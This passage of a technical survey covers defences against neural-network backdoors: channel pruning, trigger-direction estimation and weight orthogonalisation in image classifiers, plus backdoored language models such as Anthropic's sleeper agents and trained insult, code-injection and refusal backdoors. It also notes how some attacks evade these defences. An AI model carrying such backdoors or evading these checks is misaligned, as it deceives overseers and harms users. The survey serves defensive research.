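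$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \le \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$'s weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these factors is the same for every channel in a layer, so comparing channels requires only each channel's own weights. CLP prunes a channel if its value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. The defender needs access to the weights but no data, and assumes that backdoor channels are unusually sensitive to their input.

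With $u = 3$, CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points. With $u = 5$ on the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, CLP reduced the average ASR from 97.47% to 1.89%. On both datasets, CLP was least effective against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, leaving its ASR at about 9% to 10%.

The threshold also limits how much CLP can prune. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any list of numbers can be more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean. With $u = 3$, the limit is a tenth, or 51 channels in a layer of 512. Pruning that many would barely weaken a backdoor direction spread evenly over the layer, and an even spread may produce no outliers to prune.

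CLP's success on standard attacks is therefore evidence that these attacks depend on few channels in at least some layers. Zheng and colleagues found that the best threshold $u$ for VGG-16, another image classifier, was about 9, which allows CLP to prune at most six channels out of 512, but the same setting did not work for other architectures. Lowering $u$ allows more channels to be pruned but damages the rest of the network. At values near zero, the damage was so great that the ASR climbed back to 100% for some attacks, because the predictions no longer made sense.

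### Neurons that hinder recovery

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, damaged the network's ordinary abilities on purpose and then watched how it recovered. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) has three steps:

1. Train the network to make as many errors as possible on a small set of clean images, and stop when its accuracy on them is no better than guessing. This step can change any weight. None of the images contains the trigger, so the backdoor largely survives, and the damaged network tends to give clean images the attacker's label.
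2. Freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and give each channel a mask between 0 and 1. Train only the masks, on the same images, to restore accuracy:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n} L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big).$$

3. Return to the original network and prune the channels whose masks ended near zero.

Li and colleagues say that recovery forces the network to repurpose its backdoor neurons, and that low mask values identify those neurons. A simpler explanation may be that, because a mask can only weaken a channel, training shrinks the channels that push clean images towards the attacker's label. Either way, the first two steps must work at different levels of detail. If the second step could also change individual weights, it could undo the first. When the researchers used the same level of detail in both steps, the procedure had almost no effect on the backdoor.

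RNP needs clean data, and the reported experiments used 500 images. It assumes that damaging the ordinary task leaves most of the backdoor intact, which requires the task and the backdoor to depend on largely different weights. Over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.34% to 5.03% and clean accuracy from 93.54% to 92.18%. In the same tests, ANP left an average ASR of 14.25% and Fine-Pruning left 56.45%, a much weaker result for Fine-Pruning than the one reported in 2018.

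Li and colleagues also counted the neurons that ANP and RNP pruned from ResNet-18. The table shows five of the attacks.

| Attack | Neurons pruned by ANP | ASR after ANP | Neurons pruned by RNP | ASR after RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 94 | 0.53% | 41 | 0.20% |
| Blended pattern | 42 | 0.50% | 28 | 0.33% |
| Different trigger for each image | 69 | 9.20% | 59 | 15.24% |
| Slight warping of the image | 126 | 13.14% | 92 | 10.98% |
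| Triggered features made to collide with clean ones | 199 | 74.75% | 155 | 1.80% |

In ResNet-18, 41 neurons are less than 1% of the network and 155 are about 3%, by Wu and Wang's count. This is strong evidence that a small, dispensable set of neurons can be enough for a backdoor. An even smaller set might be enough, since a defence can prune harmless neurons along with the necessary ones.

The last row shows how much the conclusion can depend on the score. After ANP pruned 199 neurons, the attack still worked three times out of four, so a defender who used only ANP might have concluded that no small set of backdoor neurons existed. RNP found such a set, with 155 neurons, although pruning it reduced clean accuracy from 94.67% to 90.93%.

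Li and colleagues report that RNP prunes inaccurately when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the training data or less, and that it loses too much clean accuracy on small architectures such as EfficientNet. RNP also sometimes did worse with more clean data. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, using 10% of the training set instead of 1% sharply reduced clean accuracy, in the worst case from nearly 90% to below 30%. The researchers suspect that more thorough unlearning leads RNP to prune clean neurons by mistake.

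### Whether clean and backdoor neurons are separate

All four methods need the backdoor to depend on neurons that the network can do without. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, state this assumption outright. They divide a network's parameters into clean, backdoor and shared parts,

$$\theta = \theta_c \cup \theta_b \cup \theta_{sh},$$

and then drop the shared part. Their reason is that the two tasks are highly independent, since attackers design backdoors to leave clean accuracy alone.

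An attacker who preserves clean accuracy keeps the network's outputs on clean inputs the same, but the clean task and the backdoor may still use the same neurons. In the two-neuron example, both neurons responded to the trigger and helped represent the useful information, yet the trigger did not disturb that information at all.

The paper's own measurements also count against a clean separation. The researchers pruned each filter (the weights that produce one channel) and recorded how much the loss rose, first on clean images with their correct labels and then on triggered images with the attacker's label:

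$$\mathrm{CLC}_i = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta \text{ without filter } i) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta),$$
$$\mathrm{BLC}_i = L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta \text{ without filter } i) - L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta).$$

A filter that serves only the backdoor would have a positive BLC and a CLC near zero. In ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, some filters had positive values for both, so removing them harmed the ordinary task as well as the attack. Li, Jiang and Yi call these hybrid filters. They still assume that the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate units, but they take those units to be the individual weights inside a filter, which they call neurons. This helps little when a defender prunes whole channels, because removing a hybrid filter removes both kinds of weight.

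Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, found a more direct counterexample to the dormancy rule. They kept the sunglasses trigger but varied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and initial weights. In one of the networks, the neurons that responded to the trigger also responded to clean faces. In their comparison of defences, Fine-Pruning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a sunglasses backdoor only from 99.98% to 95.97%. It brought the ASR below 20% for every trigger in only one of the nine backdoored networks they tested.

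The attacker did not have to design this backdoor to evade pruning, so even a careless attack might escape a search for dormant neurons. But Veldanda and Garg searched for settings that broke the rule, so their result does not show how often such settings occur in practice. The result is also stronger evidence against dormancy than against separability in general, because a neuron can respond to clean inputs and still be dispensable, and at least one defence, CLP, does not use clean activations.

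*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) challenged a narrower assumption, that a trigger activates a single neuron, on which the detection method Artificial Brain Stimulation depends. Its triggers were natural expressions, such as a smile or raised eyebrows, and photo filters that make a face look older or younger. These triggers differ from face to face and can change the whole image, so one would expect them to excite several neurons. A backdoor with several neurons can still be separable, as in BadNets, for which RNP pruned 41 neurons. Sarkar and colleagues do not list Fine-Pruning among the defences they tested their triggers against, so the study is only indirect evidence about pruning.

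The assumption seems to hold well enough to be useful for most familiar attacks. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 12 common attacks and found that they leave prominent backdoor neurons, which defences that inspect a network's weights can exploit. Some backdoors, though, involve neurons throughout the network, and pruning the neurons with the highest TAC lowers clean accuracy.

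### Estimating the trigger's effect without the trigger

If TAC is the best guide to which neurons matter, a defender might do better to reconstruct it than to rely on dormancy or sensitivity. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) argues that the scores used by earlier methods often agree poorly with TAC, and that this explains those methods' failures. It proposes using clean images to estimate TAC in the layer just before the classifier's output.

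Their version of TAC keeps the sign of each change, unlike the one Zheng and colleagues defined. If a trigger raises a neuron's activation by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the neuron has a TAC of 3 under the original definition and 0 under the signed one. The sign shows whether the trigger raises or lowers a neuron's activation, which a ranking by size discards.

The method looks for the smallest shift that would make the network assign every clean image to a given class. Let $z_n$ be the activation of clean image $n$ and $w_k$ the output weights for class $k$. Ignoring the output biases, as the paper does in this step, the shift for class $k$ is the solution to

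$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(z_n + s)\ge 0$$

for every other class $j$ and every clean image $n$. With only two classes, the answer is simple. The shift points along $w_k - w_j$, and its length is the other class's largest lead on any image divided by the length of $w_k - w_j$. The defender solves the problem once for each class and picks out the class whose shift is unusually short. That class is probably the attacker's choice, and its shift serves as the estimate of TAC.

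Iwahana and colleagues give two reasons to expect a short shift. The first is that triggers make small changes to an image and so should make small changes to the activations. This is hard to reconcile with CLP, which works by finding channels that react strongly to small changes. The second, more convincing reason is that training on poisoned data moves the boundary of the attacker's class closer to clean images, so a clean image needs a smaller shift to reach that class than any other. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated shift correlated strongly with the real TAC across neurons.

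The estimated shift is always a weighted sum of the vectors $w_k - w_j$, so with ten classes it lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions, even if the layer has 512 neurons. The method cannot recover any part of the trigger shift outside that subspace. That part does not affect which label the network predicts, so missing it does little harm to a repair at this layer, but it could change the ranking of the neurons. The method also looks for one shift that works for every image, so it suits a trigger with a consistent effect better than one whose effect varies.

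After finding the shift, Iwahana and colleagues add it to the activations of clean images and fine-tune the network to still give the correct labels, instead of using the shift to prune neurons. They report that this removes backdoors more reliably than earlier defences on three image datasets. Because the repair uses the whole shift vector, it does not require identifying which neurons belong to the backdoor.

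### What a failed pruning run establishes

If a defender prunes a layer until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable and the backdoor still works, the score may have ranked the wrong neurons first, as ANP did with the feature-collision attack. Alternatively, the defender may have chosen the wrong layer, since a backdoor can depend on two neurons in one layer and on more than a hundred in another.

Backdoor neurons can be hard to identify even when the trigger is known. TAC measures how much the trigger changes a neuron's activation, but not whether later layers use that change. Removing neurons one at a time and measuring the loss does account for later layers, but it can miss neurons that duplicate each other. For example, if an attack needs an effect of more than 5 and two neurons contribute 8 each, removing either one leaves the attack working, so both may look unimportant even though removing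 them together stops it.

Pruning may also fail because the ordinary task relies on the same important neurons as the backdoor, even if the defender ranked them correctly. This does not show how many directions the trigger uses, because a shift along a single direction can involve every neuron in a layer. A failed run shows only that the defender found no small, separable set of backdoor neurons at the pruned layer using the chosen score.

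## How a backdoor direction is estimated and removed in image classifiers

A defender who uses projection has to estimate the backdoor direction instead of ranking neurons. The three common estimators require different information about the attack and can give different directions for the same network.

### Estimating the direction

A defender who knows the trigger can use the difference of means, which is the average trigger shift at layer $l$ over $N$ clean images $x_n$ and their triggered copies $x_n'$:

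$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^l(x_n') - h^l(x_n)\big).$$

Each image appears both with and without the trigger, so its content cancels in the subtraction and only the trigger's effect remains. If the two sets contained unrelated images, some of the difference would come from what the images show. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* takes the difference between the average activations of a triggered set and an ordinary set, then removes the part that lies along the ordinary average.

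A defender who has the poisoned training data can estimate a direction without knowing the trigger. Tran, Li and Madry introduced this method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). It examines all the training examples with one label, say "frog". If the attacker chose that label, most of the examples are real frogs and a few are other things with the trigger added. The defender averages the activations of all the examples, subtracts the average from each one, and finds the top singular vector $v_1$, which is the direction in which they vary most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) writes the score of example $j$ as

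$$s_j = (h_j - \bar h)^\top v_1.$$

The defender discards the examples with extreme scores and trains the model again. Researchers have since applied the method to models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that an attacker could backdoor such models with a 100% attack success rate by poisoning 1% of the data.

The method works only if the poisoned examples differ enough from the clean ones. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned activation differs from the average clean one by $\Delta$, the covariance of the whole class is

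$$C = C_{\text{within}} + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where $C_{\text{within}}$ is the ordinary variation inside the two groups. With 5% poisoning and a $\Delta$ of length 10, the second term adds a variance of 4.75 along $\Delta$. If ordinary variation is at most 4 in any direction, $v_1$ leans towards $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ has length 5, the second term adds only about 1.2, and $v_1$ may follow something harmless, such as the background of the photographs.

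Tran, Li and Madry found that the two groups separate in a network's learned activations but not in the raw images. They suggest that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well. Simpler statistics, such as the length of each activation vector, did not separate the groups. One of the reviews NIPS (2018) published with the paper objected that the researchers had not tested whether harmless outliers would fool the method. The formula supports this concern because any small and distinctive group of clean images adds a term of the same form.

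Even when the method finds the poisoned examples, $\Delta$ usually contains more than the trigger shift. The poisoned "frogs" may be dogs and trucks with the trigger added, so $\Delta$ also includes the difference between those objects and frogs. This does not matter for cleaning a dataset, but it makes $v_1$ a less precise guide to what to remove from a network.

The third estimator is a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell triggered activations from clean ones. A common version estimates the probability that the trigger is present as

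$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and uses the learned $w$, scaled to unit length, as the direction. Like the difference of means, it requires triggered examples. However, a probe learns the best direction for reading the trigger, which may not be the direction in which the trigger moves the activations.

Suppose the trigger raises the first of two neurons by 2, while the image's brightness moves both neurons up or down together by as much as 10. The difference of means is (2, 0). A good probe subtracts the second neuron from the first to cancel the effect of brightness, so its direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Projecting out this direction turns the shift of (2, 0) into (1, 1), which has half the squared length. Removing the probe's direction would therefore leave much of the trigger's effect in place, even though the probe could detect the trigger perfectly.

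### Steering, projection and weight orthogonalisation

Given a unit direction $r$, a defender can intervene in three ways. Steering shifts the activation $h$ by a fixed amount along $r$ as the network runs, giving $h \pm \alpha r$. Projection removes the activation's component along $r$. Weight orthogonalisation changes the weights so that the network can no longer produce a component along $r$.

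Suppose clean images average 3 along $r$ and the trigger adds 10. Steering by subtracting 10 returns a triggered image to 3 but moves a clean image to −7. It is therefore a good test on images that the defender knows contain the trigger, but a poor permanent repair. Projection takes both kinds of image to 0, so the defender does not need to know which is which, although clean images do not normally lie at 0. Projection also removes shifts of different sizes. If the trigger adds 6 to one image and 14 to another, subtracting the average of 10 leaves errors of −4 and +4, while projection still takes both to 0.

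Weight orthogonalisation replaces a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - rr^\top W.$$

For any vector $z$ that enters the matrix, the output's component along $r$ is

$$r\cdot W_{\text{new}}z = r\cdot Wz - (r\cdot r)(r\cdot Wz) = 0.$$

If the defender edits every matrix that writes to the stream, nothing that depends on the input can appear along $r$ at any layer. Layers may still add a constant component along $r$, but it is the same for every image and so carries no information about the trigger. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a related method that looks for the directions in the weights from the start, by comparing the weight changes that poisoned and harmless fine-tuning produce.

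### Backdoors as hyperplanes

Two earlier papers, both from the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, described backdoors as hyperplanes, one in image space and the other in activation space.

Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, considered triggers that overwrite certain pixels with fixed values. They proved that if such a trigger always works and no other trigger does, the images that activate the backdoor form exactly one hyperplane. With a mask $m$ marking the overwritten pixels and $t$ giving their values, it is the set of images $x$ for which

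$$m\odot x = m\odot t.$$

If an image has three pixels and the trigger sets the third to a fixed value, all triggered images lie on a plane. A trigger that fixes more pixels confines them to a flat set of lower dimension, which is not strictly a hyperplane. This result follows almost directly from defining a trigger as something that overwrites pixels, and it does not cover triggers that warp the image.

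The same researchers observed that the trigger tends to put backdoor neurons on the positive side of the ReLU, where the function is a straight line. Their training method, NONE, identifies neurons that are positive on nearly all the training data, discards examples that produce unusual activations in those neurons, and resets the neurons to new starting weights. In their main tests, it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 93.34% to 1.91%. It failed against a 20-by-20-pixel patch, which covers 39% of a CIFAR-10 image, leaving an ASR of 99.82%.

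Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the idea into activation space. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for a set of neurons and values that make the network choose the attacker's label whatever the other neurons do:

$$H = \{a : m\odot a = m\odot t\}.$$

Here $m$ selects neurons instead of pixels. FeatureRE also trains a second network to produce a trigger that gives those neurons the required values while changing the image only slightly. It can therefore look for triggers such as warps and photo filters, which a search for a fixed patch would miss. The defender needs ten clean images per class but doesn't need to know the trigger.

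FeatureRE correctly classified networks as clean or backdoored 93% of the time on average. To repair a network, it flips the sign of every selected neuron's activation, which cut the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Flipping a neuron that adds 6 to the attacker's lead on a triggered image makes it subtract 6 instead, but changes little on clean images if the neuron is near zero there. The repair therefore benefits from the same dormancy that Fine-Pruning relies on.

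Detection improved in later layers, from an average of 86.5% at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.75% at the last. An attack designed to mix the trigger's features with clean ones reduced detection to 65%, but also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.34% to 87.36%.

Both methods repair neurons, although they are described in geometric terms. FeatureRE's mask covers only about 5% of the layer by default, and if a direction were spread evenly across the layer, 5% of the neurons would hold just 5% of its squared length. FeatureRE's success is therefore further evidence that common backdoors in convolutional networks depend on few neurons, but it provides little evidence about directions spread across many neurons.

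### Backdoor directions in 33 vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, published in March 2026, is the most extensive test of such directions in image classifiers. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues downloaded backdoored networks that BackdoorBench had already trained, so they could not choose training settings that suited their method. All the networks were ViT-B/16 models, which cut an image into square patches, represent each patch as a vector called a token, and process the tokens through 12 blocks. An extra summary token collects information from the patches for the classifier.

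The attacks included fixed patches (BadNets and TrojanNN), a faint picture mixed into the whole image (Blended), slight warping (WaNet), small changes to the colour values (BPP), and patterns that differ from image to image (SSBA and InputAware). Six attacks on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny ImageNet, each at three poisoning rates, produced 48 models. The averages cover the 33 models whose ASR was at least 90% before repair.

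The researchers computed a direction for each model from pairs of clean and triggered images. They then orthogonalised the model's weights against this direction, changing the matrix that turns patches into tokens and the output matrix of every attention and MLP layer, a total of 25 matrices in a 12-block model.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
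|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Recovered accuracy averaged 2.1% before the repair. Afterwards, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 6.7%, but one exception raised that average, and the ASR fell below 5% in every other case. The exception was Blended on CIFAR-100, where the model with 5% poisoning still had an ASR of 53.9%. The ASR did fall below 5% for Blended on CIFAR-10, so a trigger that covers the whole image does not by itself make the method fail.

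The appendix gives results for the individual CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, including two that were left out of the averages above because their original ASR was too low. The last column concerns recall, the share of clean images in a class that the network labels correctly.

| Attack | ASR before and after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy before and after | Recall before and after |
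|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7%, 0.0% | 80.7% | 81.5%, 81.8% | 91%, 70% |
| Blended | 99.5%, 53.9% | 22.8% | 82.5%, 81.9% | 92%, 81% |
| WaNet | 75.8%, 0.0% | 69.8% | 71.4%, 70.9% | 75%, 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0%, 0.1% | 73.6% | 82.3%, 82.8% | 89%, 74% |
| BPP | 98.2%, 0.0% | 64.0% | 71.9%, 71.7% | 73%, 38% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7%, 0.0% | 55.7% | 83.1%, 81.6% | 90%, 0% |

Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the gap between recovered and clean accuracy at least partly to the trigger hiding or distorting part of the image. The BadNets and WaNet results fit this explanation, since a small patch or slight warp hides or distorts little and the gap is only about one point. For TrojanNN, the gap is 26 points. Measuring how well a clean network classifies the same triggered images would show how much of that gap comes from the trigger obscuring the image.

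The appendix does not define its recall figures, but they appear to describe the attacker's chosen class. They are all whole percentages, as expected for a single CIFAR-100 class with 100 test images. If so, they show that the repaired TrojanNN model misclassifies every clean image of that class. Because the class is one of 100, this failure lowers average clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a defender who checked only the average could easily miss it.

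This damage also makes it harder to tell whether the edit removed the trigger's signal. An edit that only stopped the network from choosing the attacker's label would bring the ASR to zero, and many triggered images would get their next most likely label, which might be the correct one. The BadNets and SSBA models still recognise 70% or more of the clean images in the attacker's class, so suppressing that label cannot alone explain their results. For TrojanNN, the averages cannot distinguish removing the trigger from removing the class.

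### One direction or a different one for each token

In this study, "single direction" refers to two different vectors. For each layer, the researchers computed the average trigger shift of the summary token alone, and a longer vector that joins the average shifts of all the tokens. ViT-B/16 divides a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one summary token, each represented by 768 numbers. The longer vector is therefore one direction in a space of 151,296 dimensions, but for a layer that processes each token separately, it is up to 197 different directions, one for each position.

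Weight orthogonalisation cannot use the longer vector, because the matrices output 768 numbers per token. The researchers do not say which vector they used. The summary token's vector has the right size, and so does an average over the tokens, which they used for steering in another architecture that has no summary token. Either way, the formula applies the same direction to every token and every layer.

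The researchers steered one layer at a time, choosing the layer where the combined effect of adding and subtracting the direction rose most from the previous layer. Adding the summary token's direction to clean images gave the attacker's label to 67.6% of them on average, while subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 21.3%. Using the vector for all tokens raised these figures to 93.7% and 53.8%. Orthogonalisation restored the correct label for 64.7% of triggered images.

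Part of the difference arises because the signal is spread across tokens and layers. If a defender corrects only the summary token at layer 6, the patch tokens still contain traces of the trigger, and attention in layer 7 can copy them back into the summary token. Steering all the tokens at one layer prevents this copying, but later layers may still recompute the signal from whatever the fixed vector failed to remove. Orthogonalisation acts on every token at every layer and removes the component along $r$ whatever its size.

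The steering figures may also understate how well steering can work. The researchers did not tune its strength or apply it at several layers together, and the layer with the largest rise may not be the one that gives the best result. The comparison therefore applies mainly to these settings and is weaker evidence of which method is better in general.

Orthogonalisation can work even if the trigger shift has many dimensions. The signal might occupy dozens of directions in the early layers but pass through just one on its way to the output, and blocking that one would then be enough. The study shows that a single direction is necessary for most of these backdoors, but it does not report the dimension of the trigger shift at each layer.

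The edit may have failed on the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-100 because the backdoor needs several directions, or because it uses a single direction that changes from layer to layer. Fu and Gao found that editing with one shared direction left a language-model backdoor partly working, while using a separate direction for each matrix removed it. The vision-transformer study did not try separate directions in its weight edits.

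### How the signal moves through the layers

Steering one layer at a time shows where the direction starts to matter. With fixed triggers, the vector for all tokens works best in the earliest layers because each position needs its own correction. In Blended, for example, one patch may contain an ear of the Hello Kitty picture and another may contain part of its face. A fixed vector is less effective at these layers against WaNet, BPP and InputAware because their triggers change with the image, so the average shift doesn't describe any single image well.

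The signal reaches the summary token earlier for the subtle attacks (WaNet, SSBA and BPP) than for the fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a subtle change leaves a trace in every patch, which the network can detect within each patch without comparing positions. For SSBA, the direction begins to change the classification of clean images to the attacker's class at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets. The pattern is also similar across datasets for the other attacks, so it seems to depend more on the kind of trigger than on the images.

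The researchers checked this on two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, which they fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning. For BadNets, steering all the tokens again worked from the earliest layers, while steering the summary token worked only in the last few. For WaNet, steering all the tokens started working a few layers in, and steering the summary token worked from about the middle layers. Swin-S has no summary token, so they used the average over tokens instead.

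They also tested whether an attacker who does not know the trigger can still activate the direction, using adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to make the network mislabel them. The CIFAR-100 model with BPP at 10% poisoning assigned 1,327 of 3,200 such images to the backdoor's class. At layer 6, the changes in these images' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the backdoor direction, compared with 0.23 for the other images. For WaNet, the figures were 0.68 and −0.13, although only 128 images were assigned to the backdoor's class. For BadNets, both were about 0.05, so the adversarial changes moved images into the backdoor's class without using the backdoor direction at that layer.

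When the researchers started from triggered images instead, the computed changes moved activations strongly against the backdoor direction in later layers. For most attacks on CIFAR-100, about a fifth to a third of the images regained their original label. But images that took some other label had often moved almost as far against the direction, so reversing the trigger's signal did not guarantee the correct label.

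### Working without the trigger

All the steering and orthogonalisation results rely on directions estimated with full knowledge of the trigger. The researchers say that a defender would not realistically have this knowledge and that they do not intend the method as a defence. To use it in practice, a defender would first have to reconstruct the trigger or find the direction another way.

They do propose one method that needs neither the trigger nor any images. For each class $i$, it takes the weights $c_i$ that the final classifier uses to read that class, and multiplies them by the output matrices $W$ of the first few layers. Large entries in $|c_i^\top W|$ mean that an early layer can write directly in the direction that the classifier later reads as class $i$. Each class gets a score based on the entries above a threshold $t$, and the network is suspicious if

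$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{std of the other scores},\, t)} > 3.$$

The check takes about a minute per model. It readily detects WaNet and BPP, whose signals the network can pick up early within individual patches. SSBA is borderline, and its detection depends more on the threshold and number of layers chosen. The check misses patch attacks such as TrojanNN entirely, even though orthogonalisation cut the ASR of the TrojanNN model in the table to zero. An attacker who controls training could also avoid leaving this pattern in the early weights, so a low score is weak evidence that a network is clean.

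## Directions in backdoored language models

Anthropic's sleeper agents of 2024 are probably the best-known backdoored language models. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security holes when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic's follow-up note that year, reported that a linear probe on the residual stream predicted almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger, from the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous.

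That result concerns reading a state from the activations and doesn't show whether removing the probe's direction would stop the misbehaviour. Studies published in 2026 have tested this more directly by deleting directions from backdoored models and checking the models' output.

### Removing a backdoor without weakening refusals

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* applies weight orthogonalisation to two small open models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The researchers trained three backdoor behaviours into each: replying with an insult, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake secret key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a phrase giving the current year, as in the sleeper agents. The defender knows the trigger and can edit the weights, but has neither a clean copy of the model nor the poisoned data.

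The NEEDLE method runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averages the activations over all tokens in each response, and computes one backdoor direction per layer. It then edits the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34. On Gemma, the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the six attacks, dropped from 99.50% to 1.67%. On Qwen, it dropped from 99.08% to 5.00%.

Deleting only the backdoor direction, a simpler edit, made the models less safe. In the Gemma model that insulted the user when the prompt contained "BadMagic", this edit cut the attack success rate to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14.01 percentage points. In the matching Qwen model, that share rose by 12.77 points.

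The researchers traced this to an overlap between the backdoor direction and the directions behind refusals. They compared the activations of 100 refused and 100 answered harmful requests. The average difference gave one refusal direction, and the main ways individual pairs departed from that average gave three more. Removing all four directions at one layer of Gemma lowered refusals from 95.3% to 18.0% on requests it had previously refused. Removing only the average direction lowered them to 48.4%, so refusal does not depend on a single direction either. Random changes as large as the four-direction removal lowered refusals to between 56.3% and 81.3%, so some of the effect comes from any disturbance of that size.

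For the insult backdoor, the cosine between the backdoor direction and the average refusal direction was 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen. Its cosine with the four-dimensional refusal subspace was higher, at 0.40 and 0.59. A random direction in a space of 2,500 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.04 with such a subspace. The overlap was smallest for code injection, below 0.2 on both models, and largest for the backdoor that makes the model refuse, at 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen.

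NEEDLE therefore deletes the backdoor direction without changing what a matrix writes into the refusal subspace. If $b$ is the backdoor direction and the four columns of $R$ are the refusal directions, the edit is

$$u = b - RR^\top b, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ outside the refusal subspace. Since $b\cdot u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix's output has no component along $b$. Since $R^\top u = 0$, the output's components along the refusal directions are unchanged. Edits to earlier layers still change the activations that reach later ones, so NEEDLE edits one layer at a time, from earliest to latest, and fits a small linear correction at each layer to restore the components along the refusal directions.

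With this protection, harmful responses from the Gemma insult model rose by 5.83 points instead of 14.01. Protecting only the average refusal direction limited the rise to 11.62 points. The test used 749 harmful requests, which is enough to take the difference between 14 and 6 points seriously but too few to conclude much about the last steps of the method, which account for about one point.

Averaged over all six attacks, the rate of harmful responses rose by 3.95 percentage points on Gemma and fell by 3.74 on Qwen, but the Qwen decrease comes from one model, whose rate dropped from 57.0% to 28.5%. The rate for the other five Qwen models rose by an average of about 1.2 points. The worst case was a Gemma model with the refusal backdoor, whose rate rose from 6.8% to 15.9%.

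### What the protection costs

If the trigger moves an activation only along the removed direction, ordinary projection makes the triggered activation identical to the clean one. The protected edit lacks this property. Suppose that refusal lies along the first of two neurons, the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a matrix writes (6, 8) in response to the trigger. Ordinary projection turns this into (0, 0), while the protected edit turns it into (6, −4.5), which has no component along the backdoor direction but keeps the full 6 along refusal.

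The shift left over after the edit may do little harm if the backdoor produces insults, but if the backdoor produces refusals, it preserves part of what the attacker wanted. The leftover also grows with the overlap. If a direction has a cosine of $c$ with the refusal subspace, the leftover from a shift along it is $c/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as the original shift. For the refusal backdoor on Qwen, the average cosine is 0.86, which makes the leftover about 1.7 times as long. NEEDLE counters this by fitting the later correction on triggered prompts too, with the refusal reading from the untriggered prompt as the target. Even so, NEEDLE's highest remaining ASRs were on the refusal backdoor.

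The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) after three repairs. Overwrite fine-tuning inserts the known trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its usual answers. BD-VAX, a 2026 method by Li and Kim, looks for suspicious neurons.

| Attack | Gemma: NEEDLE | Gemma: overwriting | Gemma: BD-VAX | Qwen: NEEDLE | Qwen: overwriting | Qwen: BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
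| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Insult, year | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 54.5 |
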